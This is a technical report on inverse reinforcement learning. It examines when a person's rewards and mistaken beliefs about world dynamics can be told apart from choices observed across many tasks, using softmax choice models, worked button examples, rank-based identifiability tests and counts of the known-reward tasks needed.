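# Inferring rewards from many tasks under one shared belief about how the world works

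## The inference problem and the shared-belief assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person wants from what the person does. An observer records the person's choices and looks for rewards that would explain them, where a reward is a number that measures how much the person wants something. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same equations. An observer who only wants to imitate the person can copy the behaviour without inferring rewards. Rewards matter when conditions change, or when the observer wants to help, because they allow predictions about situations nobody has recorded.

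The inference goes wrong when the person is mistaken about what their actions will lead to. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student knew how long the work would take has to conclude that the student wanted to finish late, when in fact the student wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work.

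One remedy is to watch the same person pursue many different goals, and to assume that the goal changes from one task to the next while the person's belief about how the world works stays the same. Any mistake in that belief is then the same in every task, so the observer may be able to find it and correct for it.

### Rewards, dynamics and beliefs

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the person is in a state *s* and picks an action *a*, and the world moves to a next state *s*′ with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. These probabilities are the true dynamics, written P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The reward r(*s*, *a*) is the number the person assigns to taking action *a* in state *s*. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about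 35% as much as an immediate one.

The person plans with a dynamics belief, B(s′ | s, a), which has the same form as the real dynamics, P, but may differ from them anywhere. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) treated the reward, B and P as unknown. They noted that a wrong transition model can make the estimated reward wrong. Most methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that B equals P, which economists call rational expectations.

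The probabilities in P are much easier to learn than those in B, because an observer can count which states follow which actions. The data show which states occurred but not which ones the person expected, so an observer can infer B only from the person's choices.

From here on, a task is one problem in which the observer watches the person. Each task has its own reward, but all tasks share the same states and actions. In a known-reward task, the observer knows the reward in advance, for instance because the experimenter told the person which target to reach.

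### The softmax choice model

To get from choices back to rewards, the observer needs a model of how rewards produce choices. Real people are not perfectly consistent, so the model has to allow for noise. The softmax choice model makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its expected long-run value, Q(s, a):

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*; the whole table of these probabilities is the person's policy. The long-run value obeys the soft Bellman equation:

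Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the person thinks it leads. V is the value function, the long-run reward the person expects from each state. It is a smoothed maximum that exceeds the value of the best action by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. (All logarithms here are natural.) Q and V depend on each other, but for any given reward, belief and discount factor, the equation has exactly one solution. A computer can approach it by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

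There are two explanations for the noise in a person's choices. In one, the person gets a bonus for keeping choices varied. In the other, the person always picks the best option, but fleeting tastes that the observer cannot see raise or lower the value of each option. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable scaling both lead to the same equations and the same behaviour. An observer therefore cannot distinguish them using any record of choices, and either will do here.

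One consequence does most of the work in what follows. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The left side is the log odds of one action against another, which the observer can measure. Behaviour therefore reveals only differences in long-run value between actions in the same state. The noise level is 1, so rewards are measured in units of log odds.

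### Why one task is not enough

Suppose a person can press a left or a right button, and each press leads to outcome X or outcome Y. The person has no preference between the buttons themselves and cares only about the outcome. Over a very long run of trials the person presses left 83% of the time, which is log odds of 1.6. Under the softmax model those log odds equal the believed chance of X after left, minus the believed chance of X after right, times how much more X is worth than Y (with any discounting already included in the worth). At least three explanations fit:

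| Believed chance of X after left | Believed chance of X after right | Worth of X minus worth of Y | Log odds of pressing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2 | (−0.8) × (−2) = 1.6 |

A person with a firm belief and a mild preference for X behaves exactly like a person with a weaker belief and a stronger preference for X. Both behave exactly like a person who prefers Y and believes the buttons work the other way round. More trials will not distinguish these people, since they only measure the 1.6 more precisely. Because two chances cannot differ by more than 1, the observer can infer that X and Y differ in worth by at least 1.6, but not which of them the person prefers.

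This matters when the belief is false. Suppose the person wants X and holds the 0.9 against 0.1 belief, but somebody has rewired the buttons so that left now leads to Y nine times in ten. An observer who sets B equal to P will conclude that Y is worth 2 more than X. A machine built to help the person based on that conclusion would always deliver Y, even though the person wants X.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited behavioural data would fix it uniquely, apart from differences that never affect behaviour (such as adding the same constant to every reward). In the two-button task, neither the belief nor the reward is identifiable. The problem is worse in larger tasks, as Rawat and Rust show by counting parameters. With 25 states and four actions, 75 numbers describe behaviour completely (three log odds per state), but the reward has 100 entries and the belief has 2,400 free probabilities.

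Fixing the belief would not by itself rescue the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take the dynamics and the policy as perfectly known and prove that the value function can still be anything at all. For any function *v* of the state there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has *v* as its value function:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

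(They write the true dynamics where B stands here, since their agent has no false beliefs; the algebra needs only the dynamics the agent plans with.) Moving from one such reward to another is potential shaping. Pick any function *h* of the state, and change the reward to

r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The new reward adds an amount based on where an action is likely to lead, then subtracts a matching amount when the person arrives. Under the belief B, these amounts cancel in expectation, so behaviour doesn't change. Under other dynamics they need not cancel, and different actions can be optimal under the original and new rewards. An observer who is wrong about B is therefore also wrong about which rewards are interchangeable.

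Setting *v* to zero in the formula of Cao and colleagues makes the reward log π(a | s). The belief drops out, so this reward fits the behaviour whatever the person believes. In the two-button task, it describes someone who enjoys pressing left 1.6 more than pressing right and does not care what happens next. The example ruled that person out by assumption, and the inference always relies, at least implicitly, on some such restriction on rewards.

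Even if the observer knows the reward and wants to infer only the belief, one task is not enough. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, warn of a degenerate solution in which a procedure fitted to a single task with a known reward may settle on the belief that every action leads to the best possible next state for that task. In a navigation task, the person would supposedly think that every move lands on the target. They offer this as an intuition, but such an extreme belief does not always fit the person's choices. If both buttons lead to X for certain, they are equally good, so the softmax model predicts 50% left presses, whereas the person made 83%. The extreme belief fits exactly only if the person chooses all actions equally often, or if the observer requires only that each chosen action be one of the best available.

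Even if the observer knows that X is worth 2 more than Y, a milder version of the problem remains, because the log odds determine only the gap between the two believed chances and not the chances themselves. The gap must be 0.8, which fits chances of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.8 and 0, or 1 and 0.2. The last pair describes an optimist who thinks that left never fails.

### One belief behind many tasks

Reddy and colleagues propose more tasks as a cure, on the ground that a single belief then has to be consistent with a varied set of policies. The premise they rely on is the shared-belief assumption. Let the observer watch the person in *n* tasks and record the policies π₁, …, πₙ. The assumption is that there are *n* rewards r₁, …, rₙ and one dynamics belief B such that, in every task *i* and for every state and action,

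Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)

with Vᵢ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qᵢ(s, a) and πᵢ(a | s) = exp(Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)). Everything carries the index *i* except B and γ. The belief may be wrong in any way whatever, but it must be wrong in the same way each time, and it must not change while the observer is watching. Reddy and colleagues think this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system, such as a remotely operated robot, and still finds it unintuitive. It looks less reasonable for a beginner, who is learning the dynamics during the very trials that the observer records.

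Assuming that a person holds the same beliefs across tasks helps an observer tell false beliefs from preferences, because the effects of a false belief should persist when the goal changes, while preferences should change with it. For example, someone who underestimates gravity in a landing game will fire the engine too late whichever pad is the target. A preference for firing late could explain one landing, but explaining them all this way would require adding the same odd preference to the reward for every pad.

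A theoretical result also suggests that an agent's behavior can reveal its model of the world. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm for the remaining case, deriving an approximate world model from a policy and its goals. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more competent or can achieve more complex goals. However, the result concerns agents that do well in the real environment, so the recovered model approximates the true dynamics, whereas the hope here is to recover a false model. The algorithm also requires the goals to be known.

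The reverse design keeps the reward fixed and varies the dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on results of this kind by letting the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates. The observer in this design knows the varying dynamics, whereas under the shared-belief assumption the reward varies and may be exactly what the observer is trying to find out. Reddy and colleagues, whose algorithm learns the belief from tasks with known rewards, report that learning the correct belief usually becomes too difficult when the rewards are unknown.

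The shared-belief assumption differs from ordinary multi-task inverse reinforcement learning, which also pools data from many tasks but does not assume that one belief about the dynamics, possibly false, underlies the behavior in all of them. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) treats the rewards of the different tasks as draws from a common distribution, so evidence about one task informs the estimate for the next. It allows the observer to be uncertain about the dynamics but does not give the demonstrator a false model of the world. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the log odds of all the agents' choices are mixtures of a few common patterns, so data from agents who have visited a part of the environment can inform estimates about an agent never observed there. Its theory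 takes the dynamics as known, and its practical method uses the transitions that actually occurred.

Neither approach protects against a false belief. If all the agents share a misconception, a method that interprets their choices using the true dynamics introduces errors into every reward it recovers, and pooling more agents does not average those errors out. The shared-belief assumption instead puts all the common structure into B and does not require the rewards to be similar.

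### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

The best-known negative result on inferring rewards from behaviour is in Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call any rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, which includes all of a person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Without some restriction on planners, then, observed behaviour cannot rule out any reward. An agent that acts on a reward inferred this way cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

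Armstrong and Mindermann find that an observer cannot rule out such an absurd planner by preferring simple explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the absurd ones contain hardly anything more. One pairs the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another pairs a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue qualitatively that a realistic account of human biases would be longer. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise instead of maximise also gives the same policy at almost the same length, so an observer who prefers simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact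 opposite. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", premises about how people plan or what they want that cannot be learned from observation alone.

The shared-belief assumption and the softmax model together form such a premise. This premise is fairly strong, since it restricts the possible planners to those that differ only in B. It rules out the planner that ignores rewards, because a person who cared only about outcomes and thought that the buttons made no difference would press each of them half the time. The reversal is harder to rule out, and the two-button table contains a small case of it: the person who prefers Y and is mistaken about which button does what. Shah and colleagues observe that assuming the same way of planning in every task does not remove the problem in general, because someone who maximises each reward behaves just like someone who minimises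 its negative. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks.

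## When every task's reward is unknown

Suppose an observer watches somebody do a hundred tasks, knows none of the rewards, and assumes the person holds the same belief about how the world works in every task. The hundred policies still leave many beliefs possible. If rewards can depend on both the state and the action, every belief fits every set of policies. If rewards depend only on the state, extra tasks rule out some beliefs, but a large family always remains. The many-task derivations below, including the two-button arithmetic, are new to this report. They use only the softmax model, the soft Bellman equation and the one-task formula of Cao and colleagues.

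### Rewards that depend on state and action

Take any candidate belief T, true or false, and for each task *i* pick any function vᵢ of the state. Then give task *i* the reward

Rᵢ(s, a) = log πᵢ(a | s) + vᵢ(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′)

We can check that this reward reproduces the behaviour by trying Qᵢ(s, a) = log πᵢ(a | s) + vᵢ(s) as the long-run value. The action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so log Σₐ exp Qᵢ(s, a) = vᵢ(s), which makes vᵢ the value function for this Qᵢ. Adding γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′) to Rᵢ(s, a) cancels the last term of the reward and gives Qᵢ(s, a), as the soft Bellman equation requires. That equation has only one solution, so Qᵢ is the long-run value, and the resulting policy exp(Qᵢ − vᵢ) is πᵢ.

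The argument treats each task separately, so the observer can choose T before looking at any data and then fit each task in turn without contradiction. The shared-belief assumption therefore rules out nothing here. Behaviour cannot refute the assumption either, because the behaviour of a person who held a different belief in every task would fit it just as well.

Rawat and Rust's parameter count supports the same conclusion. With 25 states and four actions, each new task adds 75 measured log odds and 100 unknown rewards. The unknowns outnumber the measurements by 2,425 after one task and by 2,650 after ten.

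Setting every vᵢ to zero gives the reward log πᵢ(a | s) again, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. Applied to a hundred tasks, it describes a person who has a separate set of habits for each task, enjoys each for its own sake, and needs no belief about how the world works.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The obvious response is to assume that the person values actions only for their outcomes. This is often reasonable, since people usually press a button for what it brings. The two-button example already made this assumption, which extends easily to several tasks. Suppose the person presses left 83% of the time in task 1, 31% in task 2 and 92% in task 3, so the log odds of pressing left are 1.6, −0.8 and 2.4. As before, each of these equals the difference between the person's believed chances of X after pressing left and after pressing right, multiplied by the difference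 in worth between the outcomes in that task.

| Believed chance of X after left, after right | Worth of X minus Y, task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | −2 | 1 | −3 |

All three rows give the same log odds in all three tasks. Halving the gap between the believed chances and doubling every difference in worth leaves these log odds unchanged, as does reversing the belief and every preference together. A fourth task would add one measurement and one unknown. By comparing the tasks, the observer can learn that X matters one and a half times as much in task 3 as in task 1, and that the preference in task 2 runs the other way at half the strength. But the observer can't determine the common scale or which outcome the person wants in any of the tasks.

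The general case has the same structure. Choose one action a₀ as a reference. A state-only reward cancels when the observer compares two actions in the same state, so

log [πᵢ(a | s) / πᵢ(a₀ | s)] = γ Σₛ′ [B(s′ | s, a) − B(s′ | s, a₀)] Vᵢ(s′)

Put the left sides into a matrix D, with one row for each pair of a state and a non-reference action and one column for each task. Let Δ have the same rows and one column for each possible next state, and let it hold the differences in square brackets. Let V hold the value functions, one column per task. Then

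D = γ Δ V

Cao and colleagues use the one-column version of this equation, with Δ known. Here the observer sees the product and knows neither factor. For any invertible matrix M,

Δ V = (Δ M⁻¹)(M V)

so ΔM⁻¹ and MV fit the data exactly as well as Δ and V. The new pair has to be a possible belief and a possible set of values. Values may be any numbers, so MV is always acceptable. The rows of ΔM⁻¹ have to sum to zero, because they are differences between probability distributions, and they do so if M maps the constant vector (all entries 1) to itself. To get a full belief, multiply each next-state distribution of B, written as a row, by M⁻¹. The new rows sum to 1, and the belief is valid as long as no entry is negative. If B gives every state some probability after every action, every M close enough to the identity matrix passes this test. Such a belief therefore has a continuum of equally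 good rivals around it, however many columns D has. The matching state-only rewards come from the formula of Cao and colleagues, with the new belief and the values MV put in.

In the two-button example, the second row of the table comes from the matrix M⁻¹ with 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. M⁻¹ turns the chances (0.9, 0.1) into (0.7, 0.3), and its inverse M turns the worths (2, 0) into (3, −1), which differ by 4.

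Beliefs that contain zeros do not escape, because an observer can always blur a belief even where sharpening it would produce negative probabilities. Let u be any fixed distribution over states, and consider

T(s′ | s, a) = ½ B(s′ | s, a) + ½ u(s′)

together with the reward rᵢ(s) + Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ u(s′) Vᵢ(s′). Try 2Vᵢ as the new value function. The long-run value of each action then becomes Qᵢ(s, a) + Vᵢ(s), its smoothed maximum is 2Vᵢ(s) as it should be, and the differences between actions have not moved. Think of somebody who walks straight to the kitchen. The observer can suppose that the person trusts each step and wants to be in the kitchen. Or the person thinks half of all steps end somewhere random, and also likes every place on the way, more so the closer it is to the kitchen. No further destinations will separate these two accounts.

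With 25 states and four actions, 1,176 of the belief's 2,400 dimensions remain open for any number of tasks, although counting parameters suggests that 48 tasks are enough. Each task adds 25 unknown rewards and supplies 75 log odds, so at 48 tasks the unknowns and the log odds both total 3,600. But the rows of Δ sum to zero, which limits the rank of D to 24. A matrix of rank 24 with 75 rows and *n* columns has only 24n + 1,224 degrees of freedom, or 2,376 at 48 tasks. Excluding the harmless constant that an observer may add to each task's reward, there are 2,400 + 24n unknowns, which is always 1,176 more than the degrees of freedom.

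Enough varied tasks reveal the other dimensions, which describe how the believed effects of the actions compare with one another. This works because multiplying Δ by M⁻¹ preserves the relations among its rows. With a third, middle button, for example, the observer could learn that the person sees left as twice as far from middle as right is. The observer cannot detect a distortion that affects all actions alike.

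*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) asks whether an observer who sees only states, never actions, can recover both the dynamics and the policies of many demonstrators. The same ambiguity arises in this problem because the data are a product of two unknown matrices, and inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged. Schur removes the ambiguity, except for how the actions are labeled, by requiring sufficiently diverse policies and choosing the least spread-out dynamics that fit the data. The proof relies on both matrices consisting of probabilities, so the result does not carry over to value functions, which can take any real value.

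### State-only rewards when the belief is known

All this changes once the observer knows B. Then Δ is a table of known numbers, D = γΔV is a set of linear equations, and the only question is whether they have a single solution. Cao and colleagues prove that the data fix a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when constant vectors are the only ones that Δ sends to zero. Put in terms of behaviour, any two value functions that differ by more than a constant must disagree about some choice the person faces. (They also assume that a state-only reward exists which fits the policy. With more than two actions this is a real condition, and an observer can check it by asking whether the equations have a solution at all.)

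When transitions are deterministic, or the actions are varied enough, the condition becomes one about links between states. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them in one step from some common state, and the reward is identifiable if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The reward is not identifiable, for example, in a world that alternates between day states and night states whatever the person does. Adding *c* to the reward of every day state and subtracting c/γ from that of every night state leaves behaviour unchanged, because the person never chooses between day and night.

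### Restrictions that break the tie

An observer who does not know B needs additional information or assumptions, and the usual choices differ a good deal in how much they help.

Researchers often assume that rewards are combinations of a few known features, such as distance to a target or fuel used. This assumption rules out many rival rewards, because a reward like rᵢ + Vᵢ from the kitchen example is rarely a combination of the same features. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with known dynamics in which this assumption makes the reward identifiable. In its model of a firm's investment, with 400 states and two observed environments, the relevant matrix has rank 552 without the assumption, but identification requires 799. If the reward is assumed to combine three accounting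 quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the rank reaches the required 803 and the data determine the reward exactly.

Features limit ambiguity less when the belief is unknown. In the two-button example, a single feature, "the outcome is X", still permits doubling and reversal. In longer tasks, some ambiguity remains in any state where a feature is active, because the observer cannot tell whether the person likes being in that state or believes it leads somewhere good whatever they do next.

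A belief with few parameters helps only if changing the parameters moves the belief in a direction that alters how actions compare. Someone who misjudges gravity will misjudge a long engine burn differently from a short one, and that difference can show up in the relations among the rows of Δ. If someone overestimates the chance that an action, whichever it is, fails and sends them to a random place, the error will not show up there, even though that belief has only one parameter.

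Economists commonly assume that the reward of one action is known in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that this determines the other rewards when the dynamics are known, using the example of a bus company whose engine replacement cost is known. The known reward turns the soft Bellman equation for that action into an equation for the value function alone, and the other rewards follow from the value function. But the same proof works for any belief the observer assumes, and each belief yields its own reward. Knowing one action's reward therefore removes the ambiguity due to potential shaping but does not narrow down the belief.

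An exit is more useful. If leaving ends the task, has a known total worth of zero, and the person understands this, then the softmax model makes the probability of leaving equal to exp(−V(s)). The observer can then calculate a state's value from how often the person leaves, so someone who leaves 5% of the time values that state at 3.0. Rawat and Rust describe an application by Lee and colleagues (2026) to readers of serialised fiction, who can stop reading at any episode. If V is known in many tasks and rewards depend only on the state, D = γΔV becomes a set of linear equations for Δ. This still leaves a gap, because a change in what the person expects from the reference action can be offset by a change in the state's reward.

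That gap closes if the observer is sure that the person has part of the dynamics right. Suppose the example also has two plainly labelled buttons, one that always delivers X and one that always delivers Y. The log odds between them in the three tasks are 2, −1 and 3, which equal the differences in worth between X and Y. In task 1, the log odds of the left button against the Y button are 1.8, so the believed chance of X after left is 1.8 / 2 = 0.9. In a larger problem, the well-understood actions must meet Cao and colleagues' condition on their own. They then determine the reward in each task, and a sufficiently varied set of tasks determines the beliefs about the remaining actions.

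Known-reward tasks work from the other side. If the observer knows that X is worth 2 more than Y in task 1, the gap between the believed chances has to be 0.8, and the differences in tasks 2 and 3 have to be −1 and 3. The chances themselves stay open, as they did with one task, and something similar happens in general. Write Bₐ for the matrix of next-state probabilities under action *a* and I for the identity matrix. Any valid belief with

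I − γTₐ = (I − γBₐ) M⁻¹ for every action *a*

where M again maps the constant vector to itself, gives the same behaviour as B under the same reward, whatever the reward is. (The value function changes from V to MV, which shifts the long-run value of all actions in a state by the same amount.) So even unlimited known-reward tasks need not fix a completely unrestricted belief. For inferring rewards this hardly matters, because all the beliefs in this family lead to the same set of possible rewards in every other task. It matters to an observer who wants to tell the person what they have got wrong.

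Sometimes none of these restrictions is defensible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward that fits the data and choosing the action whose worst case over that set is least bad. Suppose a machine has to deliver X or Y in task 1, and either could be worth up to 4 more than the other. Whichever the machine delivers, the person could lose 4, but choosing by coin toss limits the loss to 2 on average. They use this unavoidable worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the purpose at hand, and here it is large.

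### An unknown noise level

So far the noise in the person's choices has had a fixed level of 1. If the level is λ, log odds equal differences in long-run value divided by λ, so multiplying λ and all the rewards by the same number leaves the log odds unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, lists this among the standard limits on what choices can reveal. It also warns that a learned reward can partly reflect the person's beliefs when the model omits relevant states.

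When the belief is unknown, three quantities are hard to separate: how firmly the person believes, how much they care, and how carefully they choose. In the known-reward task, X is worth 2 more than Y and the log odds are 1.6, which fits a belief gap of 0.8 with noise 1 or a gap of 0.4 with noise 0.5. Both give reward differences of −1 and 3 in the other two tasks, so the reward differences can be recovered even though the belief can't. This works only because the noise is the same in every task. If the person was tired in task 1 and alert in task 3, part of the apparent difference in how much they care comes from how carefully they chose, so the rewards can't be reliably compared between tasks either.

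The labelled buttons would help again. In a task with a known reward, the log odds between a sure X and a sure Y are 2/λ, so they measure the noise without depending on any uncertain belief.

### Checking a model by its rank

In most realistic models, the confounded directions are too hard to find by algebra, but there is a mechanical test for them. The test solves the soft Bellman equation at plausible values of all the unknowns (the belief parameters, the reward parameters of every task, and the noise level if it is unknown), then computes the derivative of every log odds with respect to every unknown. These derivatives form a matrix with one row per log odds and one column per unknown. If a weighted combination of columns, with weights not all zero, adds up to zero, the corresponding joint change of belief and reward leaves behaviour unchanged to first order. If the rank of the matrix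 equals the number of unknowns, not counting one harmless constant per task where the model allows it, the model is identifiable near those values.

With the two buttons in *n* tasks, the unknowns are the two believed chances and the *n* differences in worth, *n* + 2 in all. The matrix has rank *n*, so two directions are undetermined however many tasks there are. One raises both chances together, and the other widens the gap between them while shrinking every difference in worth. Making task 1 a known-reward task resolves the second direction, and also knowing one of the chances resolves the first.

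The rank test covers only small parameter changes, so it cannot detect a reversal. If the observer knew that X and Y differ by 2 in task 1, but not which is better, the gap would count as identifiable under the test even though 0.8 and −0.8 both fit. The result also depends on the parameter values used. For example, if a person thinks the buttons do the same thing, the derivatives with respect to all the rewards are zero. It is therefore sensible to repeat the computation at many parameter values.

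Nearly confounded directions also matter in practice, because in a finite sample they behave much like exactly confounded ones. Rolland and colleagues note that rank is very sensitive to small errors, and for their own problem they derive a safety margin based on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix responds in each direction. If the estimated transition matrices are off by at most ε, their rank condition still holds for the true matrices when the second-smallest singular value exceeds ε √(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constant.) With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε.

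### One reward under several known dynamics

Results are much more favourable in the reverse case, where the reward stays fixed and the dynamics vary in a known way. The one-task formula expresses the same reward in each of two environments, so equating the two expressions eliminates the reward and leaves linear equations in two unknown value functions. With 25 states and four actions, there are 100 equations for 50 unknowns. The two-environment result of Cao and colleagues holds whenever the environments differ enough for these equations to leave only a constant undetermined. Two different discount factors can replace the two environments.

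The original condition is awkward to verify, so Rolland and colleagues replace it with an equivalent one that a computer can check. A matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank was 35, as required, in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. In a grid with 100 cells, changing the share of random movement from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to recover the reward.

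They also prove that no number of environments identifies an unrestricted reward if the state includes something that develops by itself, such as the weather or the stock market, because the person never gets to choose between one kind of weather and another. This ambiguity may not matter for prediction. In a windy version of the grid with 400 states, the rewards that fit four observed experts' behavior differed from the true one but still led to the right policy under new wind patterns.

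The mirror case, in which many environments share one reward, works because the dynamics the person plans with are known. Each new environment then adds only an unknown value function, and the equations stay linear. Under the shared-belief assumption, each new task adds an unknown reward, and the equations are no longer linear because the unknown belief multiplies the unknown values. Switching to the mirror design doesn't avoid the problem, since its theorems require knowing the dynamics that the person plans with in each environment. If the person has false beliefs about two environments, an observer who assumes the true dynamics will misinterpret both policies.

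Another line of work assumes that the dynamics are known and that rewards differ between tasks by known amounts. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), an experimenter chooses the environments in which to observe someone acting on one fixed reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into an unknown part that the person brings to every task, such as concern for health or courtesy on the road, and a known part specific to the task. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the unknown part by binary search. In each state the person either stays or moves to a reference state with zero reward, and this choice shows whether the sum of the unknown and known parts is above or below zero. The search can run on all states at once, so if the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1,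 ten tasks are enough to find each of them to within 0.001, however many states there are.

Amin and colleagues also study a fixed environment in which only the known part of the reward varies. The unknown part is still identifiable if the available policies produce sufficiently varied patterns of state visits. This setting comes close to the many-task design, since the dynamics stay the same while the goals change, except that here the person understands the dynamics perfectly.

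A known bonus can also help with false beliefs. Suppose the person in the two-button task has an unknown preference for X, and the experimenter adds a bonus worth 1 to X. The log odds rise from 1.6 to 2.4. The increase of 0.8 per unit of bonus is the gap between the believed chances, and dividing 1.6 by it gives the original preference of 2. If the person's belief and preference were both reversed, the log odds would instead fall from 1.6 to 0.8. This method works even when no task's whole reward is known, as long as the observer knows the change in reward and is confident that the person values the bonus at its stated worth.

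## How many tasks are needed when rewards are known

An observer who knows the rewards in some tasks can learn the person's dynamics belief from them, then use that belief to infer the rewards in the other tasks. The number of known-reward tasks needed depends mostly on how freely the belief may vary. For a grid of 49 cells, the minimum ranges from 1 to 64 tasks, and some pairs of unrestricted beliefs can't be told apart with any number of tasks.

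### Counting measurements against unknowns

Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Unlimited data from one softmax task give one log odds for every state and every action other than the reference action, which makes |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. An unrestricted belief has a separate next-state distribution for each of the |S||A| pairs of state and action. Each distribution has |S| − 1 free probabilities, since the last one follows from the rest. When the observer knows the rewards, the belief is the only unknown, so *n* tasks can determine it only if

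n |S|(|A| − 1) ≥ |S||A|(|S| − 1), or n ≥ |A|(|S| − 1) / (|A| − 1)

A problem with 25 states and four actions needs at least 32 tasks. Extra actions lower this minimum only a little, because the factor |A|/(|A| − 1) falls from 2 with two actions to 1.33 with four and never goes below 1. The minimum therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two tasks can measure the same thing. The two-button example has two unknown chances, and each task supplies one log odds, so the condition requires two known-reward tasks. But every such task measures only the gap between the chances, so the second adds no information. Inferring rewards requires only this gap (0.8 in the example), so one known-reward task is enough for that purpose.

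With limited data, the size of the known reward difference matters too. Suppose the gap is 0.8 and the observer sees 400 presses. If X is worth 2 more than Y, the log odds have a standard error of about 0.13, so the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.07. If X is worth only 0.1 more, the person presses almost at random, and the standard error of the gap is about 1.0, which makes the estimate useless. A very large difference is also uninformative, because if X is worth 10 more, the person presses right rather than left only about once in 3,000 trials. For this gap, the most informative difference is about 3.

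### What makes two tasks different

Suppose for a moment that the observer also knows the value function Vᵢ of each task. Under the softmax model Qᵢ(s, a) = log πᵢ(a | s) + Vᵢ(s), so the soft Bellman equation becomes

γ Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) = log πᵢ(a | s) + Vᵢ(s) − rᵢ(s, a)

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side, so for any one state and action, each task gives one linear equation in the same |S| unknown probabilities. The probabilities must also sum to 1, which gives one more equation. The system has a single solution exactly when every function of the state is a weighted sum of the value functions and the constant vector. This takes at least |S| − 1 tasks. If the observer is sure that only *m* states can follow the action, such as the adjacent cells of a grid, only the values of those states matter, and *m* − 1 suitable tasks are enough.

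Tasks therefore count as different only to the extent that their value functions differ. Adding 5 to every reward in a task raises its value function by the same amount in every state. The constant vector already accounts for this shift, so the new task adds no information.

Two goals close together add little for a similar reason. From most of the grid the person heads the same way for both, and the two value functions are nearly equal apart from a constant. Suppose their difference varies by no more than 0.1 across the states that might follow an action, and γ is 0.9. An observer who assigns half of the believed probability to the wrong next states then gets the predicted contrast between the two tasks wrong by at most 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 log odds. If the person chooses two actions about equally often, 1,600 choices in that one state give a standard error of about 0.05, so the mistake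 could easily go unnoticed. Goals at opposite ends of the grid give contrasts many times larger.

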